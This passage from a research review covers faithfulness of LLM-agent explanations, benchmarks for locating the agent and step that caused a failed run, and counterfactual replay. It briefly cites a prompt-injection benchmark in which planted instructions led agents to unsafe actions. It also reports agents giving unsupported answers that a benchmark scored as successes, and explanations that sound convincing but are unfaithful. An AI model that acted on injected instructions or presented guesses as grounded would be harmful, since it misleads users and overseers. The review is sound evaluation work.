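| Explanation agrees with the predicted level of risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Grounding in clinical guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of specific patient values (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The four agents' explanations included more guidelines and more of the patient's own measurements, so a doctor might well prefer them. But these explanations were less related to the features that drove the prediction.

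This can happen because neither version received the SHAP values or any other information about how the predictor worked. Both had only the patient's data and the predicted probability of death, so they had to guess the predictor's reasons from medical knowledge. Suppose the predictor rates an 84-year-old as high-risk mainly because of age, low oxygen and poor kidney function. The guideline agent finds that the patient's blood pressure meets a criterion for shock, and the final agent builds the explanation around that. The explanation may be medically sound and true of the patient, even though blood pressure may have barely affected the prediction. An agent whose job is to find guideline criteria adds such reasons whether or not the predictor used them.

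Fourteen cases are too few to prove much. The figures for agreement with the predicted risk correspond to 13 and 11 cases, a difference of two patients. The 95% confidence intervals for overlap, 0.075 to 0.279 and 0.018 to 0.143, share a good part of their range. Only the gain in guideline grounding is clearly larger than the noise, and it is unsurprising because one agent was instructed to apply guidelines.

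Both versions also ran on a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Such a model may fail to carry the predicted risk accurately through four steps where a larger one would succeed. An automated procedure matched phrases in the text to the predictor's features, and no clinicians scored the explanations. The study is best read as an example of how explanations can be detailed without being faithful, and it does not establish how often this happens.

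### Agents that check explanations against the model

Unlike the agents in the intensive-care study, those in He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, have a reference to check their explanations against. A narrator turns a table of SHAP values into prose. An evaluator then extracts what the prose says about each feature's rank, direction and value, and a simple program compares this with the table. In one example, this check found that a narrative gave the wrong figure for how often a student went out and reversed the effect of another feature. The narrator then revises the text. In the best of their systems, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. A narrative counts as unfaithful if it disagrees with the table, so a faithful one describes the predictor accurately only if the table does.

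Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, checked explanations against the program being explained. They trained three programs to play a survival game with different aims, one of which was to find diamonds, and had language-model agents explain the programs' moves. Their method, FAX, breaks a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. If the draft says the program made a move because of iron, for instance, the agent can remove the iron from the game state and see whether the program still makes that move. FAX drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

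The language model that powered the agents also scored their explanations. It used each explanation to predict the player's moves in five altered situations, and the researchers then ran the player to check the predictions. Across 41 scenarios, a language model without tools scored 0.14, agents that could use analysis tools freely scored 0.18, and agents with a fixed workflow of planning, tool use and drafting scored 0.17. Asking the agents to reflect on their draft and revise it gave 0.18. With the tests, the score rose to 0.46.

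This is some of the best evidence on the value of dividing the work, because the versions differed in few other respects. The fixed workflow did not measurably improve faithfulness, but testing claims against the player more than doubled the faithfulness score. Every version that used a language model scored 0.95 or higher for fluency, so readers could not have judged faithfulness from the quality of the prose.

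A score of 0.46 still means more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison may also make FAX look somewhat better than it is, since an explanation that reports a few directly tested behaviours leads to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. The tests raised token use from 14,900 to 38,700 per question.

The benefit may not show on familiar datasets. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74 against 0.70 for FAX. It could apparently predict what the classifiers would do from general knowledge. After the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the plain model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same, at 0.71.

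Without such tests, further rounds of revision may make explanations worse. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), advice for rice growers improved until the second to fourth round, then became wordier and more abstract.

### Debates and a simulated courtroom

Some systems have agents debate each other, which produces long transcripts of their reasons. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) measured the accuracy of the answers from such debates and how well the evidence supported them, checking each claim in a response separately. In one type of debate, accuracy fell to 88% of its level without debate, while the support score fell by 43%.

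Shin offers a mathematical reason. Let E be the evidence, Oᵗ the agents' texts after round t, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If agents in each round work only from the previous round's texts, then on average

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

so later rounds cannot recover evidence that earlier ones lost. The inequality allows for no loss at all, and it stops applying once agents reread the evidence. A protocol in which they did so kept 98% of the original support score. There is no dependable human standard for checking these scores, because the people whom Shin asked to rate faithfulness agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of at most 0.018.

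*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) sets up a debate designed to make decisions auditable. Language models play a prosecutor, a defender and a judge, who consider whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years, using facts from a US survey. The prosecutor and defender each make an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument, and the judge gives a verdict in the seventh turn. The log records everything they write, including the private strategies they prepare before speaking and the judge's changing prediction and confidence.

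Although this record is unusually complete, Chun and colleagues call the transcripts plausible rather than faithful explanations, because the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. This is a good reason to distrust the confidence figures, but it does not show whether the explanations are faithful, since a judge could accurately report an overconfident belief.

The assigned roles are a better reason for caution. The prosecutor argues for rearrest in every case because its prompt requires it to, so its arguments are not its reasons for taking that side. The arguments could still have contributed to the verdict if the judge relied on them. Chun and colleagues also write that transcripts let experts "trace exactly how" demographic features and criminal history influenced a prediction. They did not test this claim, and plausible transcripts are far from enough to support it.

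The debate made results more consistent across models, reducing the spread in F1 scores from 0.08 to 0.04. It used about 9,100 tokens per case, 11 to 14 times as many as a single chain of thought, and barely improved on the best results from a simple prompt. The most accurate judge was right 76% of the time. Since 72% of the people in the data were not rearrested, always predicting "no" would have been nearly as accurate.

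## Benchmarks for finding the responsible agent in a trace

A trace can help a developer find where a failed run went wrong, even though it may not show why an agent acted as it did. Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. To test it, researchers collect failed runs labelled with both, then ask a language model, called the judge, to identify them from each trace. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled step, known as the decisive step.

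The responsible step is harder to identify than the responsible agent because a trace usually has more steps than agents. If a run has four agents and 32 steps, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right agent and a 1 in 32 chance of picking the right step. But a developer usually needs to know the step, since an agent that acted ten times may have gone wrong only once.

### Who&When

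The benchmark Who&When, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs on general-purpose tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from teams that the Captain-Agent program assembled automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. Human experts settled the labels for both groups over several rounds. Captain-Agent's runs (the "short runs" here) average about 10 language-model calls, and Magentic-One's (the "long runs") about 29.

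Judges examined the traces in three ways. In the first, the judge reads the whole trace at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers the source of the failure. It therefore has to decide before it sees the consequences, and in the refund example, step 1 looks harmless until someone notices that the payment was wrong. In the third, the judge picks the half of the trace it thinks contains the error, then splits that half and picks again, until one step remains. A 32-step run takes five such choices, and a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will find the right step in about a third of runs.

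The first results were poor. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs and the right step in about 13% when given whole traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports original step-level accuracies of 25.5% on short runs and 8.8% on long ones.

Newer judges do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores in October 2026:

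| Judge | Long runs, agent | Long runs, step | Short runs, agent | Short runs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.14% | 35.71% | 66.67% | 50.79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.57% | 39.29% | 61.90% | 46.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.86% | 28.57% | 57.14% | 42.86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.86% | 35.71% | 65.08% | 52.38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.14% | 25.00% | 61.90% | 50.79% |

The scores are given to two decimal places, but the test is too small to be that precise. Every score is a multiple of 1/28 for the long runs and 1/63 for the short ones, so the judges apparently read 28 long runs and 63 short ones, about half of the benchmark. On the long runs, Claude Opus 5 would then have named the right agent 23 times and the right step 10 times. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 28 is about 21% to 54%. The older Opus 4.8 would have found the right step 11 times, so the table is little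 help in ranking these models. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, because a judge with the original 8.8% accuracy would have found only two or three steps. Some of the improvement could still come from different prompts, or from newer models having been trained on this public benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues credit a judge with finding the right agent if that agent acted at the step the judge named. In 13 of the 28 long runs, Opus 5 named the right agent but not the labelled step. This can easily happen when one agent, such as an orchestrator, acts many times in a run. Gemma 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, named the right agent in 60.71% of the long runs but the right step in only 7.14%. High agent-level accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge has understood the failure.

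### What a judge gains from seeing the inputs

Who&When's traces contain only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues looked through its 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. The labels for those runs may be partly guesswork, so a judge whose answer differs from the label is not necessarily wrong.

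Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains full traces of 220 failures, selected from 380 runs. Captain-Agent produced 85 and Magentic-One 91. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. They recorded the agents' inputs without changing the agents' code, by routing every call to a language model through a program that saved the request and the reply.

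They then removed parts of the record and measured how well a judge still did. The judge was GPT-4o with tools for looking up individual steps, and it also received the correct answer to each task or, for programming tasks, the test results.

| What the judge could see | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and description of the system | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Full trace, no description | 0.57 | 0.23 |
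| Outputs and description, no inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step-level accuracy by 76%, from 0.17 to 0.30. Part of that gain comes from the description of the task, the agents' prompts and the system's design. Adding only the inputs to a record that already has this description still raises accuracy from 0.19 to 0.30. An auditor who has to choose what to store should keep both the description and the inputs.

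Even with every input available, this judge found only 30% of the decisive steps. Without the correct answer to the task, which many real investigations lack, it found 26%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would presumably find more steps. A newer model might also be better at guessing the missing inputs, so the benefit of full traces could be smaller or larger than it was for GPT-4o.

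In Who&When, reading the trace step by step gave the highest step-level accuracy. In TraceElephant, GPT-4o did best when it read the whole trace at once, with a step-level accuracy of 28.1%, compared with 16.7% when it read step by step and 12.9% when it used binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overload the judge when it reads them in increasingly long pieces.

Errors were much easier to find near the end of a run. In Magentic-One's traces, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Early errors, such as a bad division of the task, often have no visible effect until much later. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, where the judge was least accurate.

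### Blame for a missed check

To label a decisive step, someone has to decide what makes a step decisive. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min {t : every valid continuation of the run after step t fails}

Under this definition, an early mistake is not decisive if a later agent could have corrected it. When a verifier is supposed to catch such mistakes and misses one, the annotators label the verifier's step as the decisive mistake.

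In the refund example, the retriever passes on last year's policy at step 1, but the run can still succeed because the checker could open the document store and find the current policy. Instead, the checker approves the $120 refund at step 3, and the writer only announces the amount. This makes step 3 the decisive step and the checker the responsible agent.

This assumes that checking the policy is part of the checker's job. If the shop had asked it only to check the arithmetic, there would have been no later chance to catch the mistake, and the blame would go back to the retriever. The answer depends on how the shop assigned the roles, which may appear only in the system description and not in the agents' messages. This may be one reason the judge did worse without the description.

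Zheng and colleagues describe the label in Who&When as the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. In the refund run, that would be the retriever's step, step 1. A judge could analyze the run correctly, give that answer, and still be wrong by TraceElephant's definition. Neither label alone is much use to the shop, which should probably fix both agents.

Annotators also can't establish that a failure was "inevitable" just by reading the trace. An agent's output varies from run to run, so there is often a small chance that a later agent will notice the problem without being asked to look for it. In practice, annotators have to judge which recoveries the system had a reasonable chance of making, given its design.

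Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of debugging such systems, labelled TraceElephant. Before they discussed any cases, their Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, but a fourth expert working alone might well choose different labels, particularly for the step. Small differences between judges may therefore reflect only how closely their answers happen to match these annotators' reading of the run.

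Many runs also contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 traces from the TRAIL benchmark and found that 81% had several annotated errors, with an average of about four per trace. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this with MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several expert attributions for the same failure. A judge could then get credit for naming either the retriever or the checker if experts had proposed both.

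### Naming the last step without reading

Labels can also follow a pattern that a judge could exploit without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Most of these agents failed by giving up. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the reservation change the task required.

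No action in such a run made the goal unreachable, so Naagarajan and Streif followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. On three sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse on all three sets because it tended to choose an earlier cause. In the second set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step, so any answer for those runs would have been right.

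Researchers restored runs to earlier states to check whether a particular step had put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures in a larger set had such a step. On failures where one was confirmed, the rule of always blaming the last step did about as well as random guessing.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a range of 67% to 96% as a result on existing benchmarks, but that range comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own runs, where giving up was common. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind is to name the last step in long runs, which is right 12% of the time, and the first step in short runs, which is right 16% of the time.

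These rates are low, but they put the judges' scores in perspective. Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from the judge's accuracy:

L = Acc(judge) − Acc(best position rule)

L is negative for the original 8.8% on Who&When's long runs, because naming the last step would have been more accurate. For Claude Opus 5, L is about 24 points on the long runs and 35 on the short ones, so position alone clearly does not account for the newer scores. These figures are approximate because the position rules' rates come from the whole benchmark and Opus 5's scores come from about half of it.

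A further test shows how much depends on what the judge thinks it should look for. Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, found 41% of the labelled steps in one set of airline runs and 5% in another. When the prompt explained that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Most of its apparent errors in the first set had been a disagreement about the definition. (*ReplayRCA* avoids labels by re-running the failed task with the judge's proposed correction, and there, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.)

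### Errors planted on purpose

If researchers cause the failure themselves, they don't need experts to agree on where it started. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error at one step, and lets the run continue. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to train its own method, explains that Who&When Pro keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, covering text, images and video and 18 kinds of error.

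The label then has a causal basis, because the original run succeeded and the altered one failed. But this doesn't resolve the disagreement about missed checks. Suppose someone takes a successful refund run and replaces the retriever's output with last year's policy. If the checker doesn't catch the outdated policy, Who&When Pro's method would label the retriever, whereas TraceElephant's annotators would label the checker.

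Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, ran judges on one part of this benchmark, 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text-based game. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error. GPT-4.1 identified the step with the error in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores look high compared with those on Who&When's long runs, but the comparison is rough because Xu and Gao wrote their own prompt for the judges.

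They also trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step without comparing steps. It found the error in all 311 runs. On 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents, it found the error in 95.2% when given only the agents' reasoning. A top score therefore did not require checking whether a step contradicts an earlier one.

ALFAgent's runs had an even simpler clue. The agent wrote no reasoning after the injected error, so the last step with reasoning was the labelled one in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, the smaller model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one 31 to 36. A developer who chose a debugging tool by its score on these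 runs could get one that mainly detects where the reasoning stops.

The ordinary judges had not relied on this clue. The same added text lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 9, and the judges changed none of their 361 correct answers to the new last step with reasoning. Their accuracy of nearly 60% therefore seems to come from reading what the agent wrote. Deleting all the reasoning cut their accuracy by 42 to 46 points. The reasoning was thus very useful for locating errors, and it could be useful whether or not it was faithful.

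Xu and Gao cannot tell whether their classifier detected traces of the injection or mistakes that were obvious from the step's text alone. In one ALFAgent run, the agent treats a CD as a cellphone, which a careful reader could spot without seeing any other step. If most injected errors are this obvious, the benchmark is valid but easy.

Results on another benchmark, AFTraj, suggest that injected errors differ from natural ones. A classifier that read the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Both scored 50.3% overall on the benchmark's 108 injected and 55 natural failures, but a different mix would have put one of them ahead. All the coding failures were injected, so differences between tasks may explain part of the contrast. Results on natural failures are nevertheless more relevant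 to a developer whose agents fail on their own.

A fixed guess can score about as well as GPT-4.1 on some measures. On *Who&When Pro*'s video runs, always guessing the final step scored 63.3%, while GPT-4.1 scored 59.8%. Agent-level scores have a similar problem. In the benchmark Aegis, where several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

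### Information that judges don't put in their answers

A judge's activations may also contain information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Who&When with seven small open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They examined the judge's activations as it read the trace, not those of the agents that failed.

The probe's input was the judge's hidden state at the last token of each step in a trace. It was trained on labelled runs to distinguish decisive steps from all the others. On new runs, it scored every step, and the step with the highest score was its prediction of the decisive step.

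Zheng and colleagues then tried to bring this information into the judge's own answers, with a method they call grafting. It uses the model's attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. From the training runs, they selected up to five heads that most often attended to the labelled step, and up to five others that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new run, the method picks a step by a vote based on where the first group's attention falls. It then adjusts the second group's activity to make the model more likely to write that step's number.

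| Step-level accuracy across the seven models | Best of three prompts | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Long runs | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs, although it sometimes lowered agent-level accuracy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show.

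The probe could also have scored well by learning patterns specific to the benchmark, such as which positions or phrases tend to go with the label, since it learned from labelled runs and the prompted models did not. Xu and Gao's word classifier did something like this on *Who&When Pro* without access to a model's activations. A similar classifier trained on the same Who&When runs would be a fairer comparison than a prompted model. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter model found 47.6% of the steps in short runs, suspiciously close to the 50.8% that Claude Opus 5 found when prompted.

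Grafting is somewhat better evidence because it uses the model's own attention. But the labels also determined which attention heads to use, so the heads could track the same habits. The experiment does show that software can extract more from a trace than a low-scoring prompted judge does.

### Sorting failures by type

Some researchers classify failures by type instead of locating them in the trace. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 failure modes, based on more than 1,600 traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from it that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

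Classifying failures by category helps when no single agent is responsible. In the refund example, the orchestrator asked the checker to approve an amount without giving it the current policy. A developer who classified the failure as incomplete verification might change what the orchestrator passes on, which would help with many future refunds. But the category doesn't identify the responsible step, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that MAST can't evaluate step-level attribution for that reason. The categories also come from reading traces, so they describe how a failure looks without testing what caused it.

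Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley applied MAST to 310 traces of agents working on IT operations, as described in Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*. Failed runs by the strongest of the three models, Gemini-3-Flash, tended to contain isolated failure modes, while in failed runs by Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, several problems compounded one another. A single decisive step reasonably summarizes a run with an isolated failure, but when problems compound, fixing the labelled step may leave enough other errors for the run to fail anyway.

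## Re-running a recorded run to test an explanation

A finished trace shows what came before a failure, but the same things may also come before successes. The failure taxonomy MAST lists poor verification as a failure mode, yet its developers found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites this finding to argue that labelling finished traces cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

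Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the problem themselves with a benchmark in which attackers plant harmful instructions in the material that agents read. Service responses carried the instructions behind 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but they also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the tasks that the two researchers could classify, so the first figure alone isn't evidence that agents trust services too much. After adjusting for the kinds of attack and risk, they found that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high when the instructions came from services as when they came from local files and memory (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 2.02). The data therefore don't show whether the source of the instructions made any difference.

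In counterfactual replay, a developer restores a recorded run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the system continue. The developer can then compare the new run with the original, which a trace alone does not allow.

### The procedure and the placebo

In the refund example, the shop could test whether the retriever's outdated policy caused the $60 overpayment. It would restore the system to its state just before step 1, including the messages, the document store and the payment records. It would then replace only the retriever's output, using the current policy, and let the calculator, checker and writer run with the same models and prompts. A program would check whether the customer receives $60.

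The shop has to do this several times because language models choose their words partly at random. It also needs to know how often the run would succeed without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Chance can also turn a failure into a success, so a success after a correction does not by itself show that the correction helped.

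A placebo replay measures what a restart does by itself. The shop restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the system continue. Canale and Soulis score a correction by subtracting the placebo's success rate:

R(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ is its replacement, and k is the number of continuations of each kind. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

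Suppose the customer receives the right amount in 4 of 5 continuations with the current policy. In the placebo runs, the retriever passes on last year's policy again, but in 1 of 5 the checker happens to open the document store and corrects the amount. The score is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or 60 points. Without the placebo runs, the shop would have attributed 80 points to switching to the current policy.

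Ten runs is a small sample. If the correction made no difference and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those five would be among the corrected runs by chance about 10% of the time.

The shop could also change what an agent reads instead of what an agent did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four such changes to an agent's history: repairing its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing text with neutral text of the same length, and planting an error. In an experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought.

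Changing the history does not undo the original error's effects on the world. If a wrong refund has already gone out, a developer can delete every mention of it from an agent's input, but the money is still missing from the account. The replay then measures only the effect of what the agent read. To measure the full effect of the refund, the developer has to restore a state from before the payment.

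### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis used this score in ReplayRCA, a benchmark published in October 2026. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they read policies, issue refunds, cancel orders and write to customers. The simulation is deterministic, so repeating the recorded actions restores any earlier state. The software also checks that every observation is identical to the recorded one.

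The benchmark contains 62 systematic failures. For each one, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. When the researchers replayed its run from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, it succeeded at most once in five tries.

Thirteen models each read the full trace of a failed run, then named one step and one replacement action. The software removed or shortened any free text in the replacement, so the models couldn't just tell the agent what to do. The agent then continued five times after the replacement and five times after a placebo.

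Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark does not rank the models reliably. It also does not show that they are equally good, because each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Some models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 points, but it scored 47.4 when it could reason for longer.

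There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which no single action can fix. Consistent with this, the models' average score was 13.4 points when a run had ended with three or more kinds of error, and 73.5 when it lacked only a refund and a proper email.

For the placebo, the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If they had not subtracted this rate, a model that could not diagnose any of the failures could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of them.

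GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong model, dropped 17.1 points, from 45.2 to 28.1, when it had to act at the last step. When models chose the last step themselves, 90% of continuations succeeded, but they mostly chose it for runs that needed only one final action.

Agreement with other models about the faulty step was also a poor predictor of repair score. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth on repair.

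In a separate test, models watched the runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one action just before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on the 62 failing runs, compared with 45.2 with hindsight. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference. Knowing that a run failed may make its mistakes easier to find, at least for some models.

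All these results come from one simulated shop, and a single small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Why a repair may not identify the original cause

In one of ReplayRCA's failures, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds correctly, but at step 43 of 44 it sent the customer an incomplete email. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

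| Correction | Models | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a better email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Issue a larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

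Looking up an order at step 34 scored as well as some of the rewritten emails, although the checker had rejected the email itself. The lookup may have given the agent a fact that it later put in the email. Some of the successes may also have been luck, since there were only five continuations.

In the last row, the correction made every continuation fail because the original refund at step 42 was right. When the original refund was repeated, the agent could still write a new email at step 43, and three of those five runs succeeded.

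A good score therefore means that changing this action at this point makes success more likely. Several changes may do that, and none of them has to be at the step where the trouble began. In the refund run, the shop could correct either the retriever or the checker. Canale and Soulis accept both kinds of repair because an operator mainly wants to know what works. To study why agents fail, they recommend adding labels to the same runs.

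Even a successful re-run may be misleading. One of the tasks used by Luan and colleagues asks how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The agents failed because the pages they retrieved did not contain the observations. In a fresh run without guidance, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success, although they still lacked the evidence. Under two other methods, one that asked the system to reconsider and one that gave it a critic's advice, the agents reported that the rate could not be determined, and the benchmark counted both results as failures.

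### What other replay methods change

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) mainly has an agent make the same decision again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to other agents. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inserts a corrected action written by a model that has access to the right answer. SymTrace, a system by Luan and colleagues, adds advice to an agent's prompt.

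| Method | Main change to the run | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | A fresh decision by the same model at one step | Artificial runs with known causes |
| DoVer | A new plan or instruction from the orchestrator | Share of resumed runs that succeeded |
| AgenTracer | A corrected action, tried at each step in turn | Accuracy of a model trained on the resulting labels, and gains in other systems |
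| SymTrace | Advice in the prompt at one step | Share of 536 failures repaired, compared with full reruns and other steps |

A fresh decision changes the outcome only if the agent might have decided differently. Every later step also runs again, so a harmless early step can seem important because redoing it gives a faulty later step another chance to go right. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a statistically clear effect. In the refund run, redoing the writer's step would not change the amount. If redoing the checker's step sometimes led to the right refund, the method would attribute the failure to the checker's step.

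This approach can miss a mistake that an agent always makes. If the search tool always ranks last year's policy first, the retriever may pass it on every time. Having the retriever decide again would then change nothing, even though the right policy would make the run succeed. Causal Agent Replay can also force a different action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch models. Forcing the retriever to return the current policy would reveal the problem.

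Shah tested the method on artificial runs. In one, failure required mistakes at two particular steps, and each mistake had a 30% chance of recurring when the step was redone. The Shapley value should be 0.455 for each of these steps. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but little evidence of how well the method finds causes in real agents' runs.

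DoVer splits a long run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, because each attempt may fail for a different reason. A model proposes what went wrong in an attempt and writes an edit to fix it. The system then resumes from the edited point three times. On tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the resumed runs succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on easier assistant tasks and 49% for a different system working on mathematics problems.

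Ma and colleagues did not run a placebo, so some of these runs might have succeeded without the edit. In ReplayRCA, repeating an agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but restarting a run could have a large enough effect to matter.

DoVer also records whether the agents carried out the edit. In one run, the model guessed that a browsing agent had failed to find a file, which the agent had already opened. The agent followed the instruction to open it and the run still failed, so Ma and colleagues considered the guess refuted. In another run, the agent was told to scroll to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so. The researchers called that result inconclusive, along with 57 of the 99 attempts on one group of tasks. After they added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer repaired three previously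 inconclusive cases.

A refutation is less certain when a run contains several mistakes. For example, correcting the checker's instructions may bring no progress because the calculator makes another error, even if the checker was also at fault.

Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs because agent messages alone are not enough to restore a run. They ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step, including the earlier messages sent to the models and the browsing history. A readable log may therefore lack the information needed to test an explanation drawn from it.

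Zhang and colleagues use replay to produce training data. A model given the right answer corrects the first action of a failed run, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second action instead, and so on. The earliest correction that leads to success determines the label. The researchers also plant errors in successful runs, and together the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

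They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels. It found 20.7% of the decisive steps in Who&When's long runs, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4, though newer general-purpose models have done better. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. The labels are evidently useful for training, but these tests do not show that any particular label identifies the true cause.

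Chance could produce quite a few wrong labels, because the published procedure continues the run only once after each correction and stops at the first success. If every restart had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, a run with 20 steps would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one lucky success. The correcting model also has the answer. It is instructed not to reveal the full solution, but a hint at an early step might still make a run succeed when the real mistake came later.

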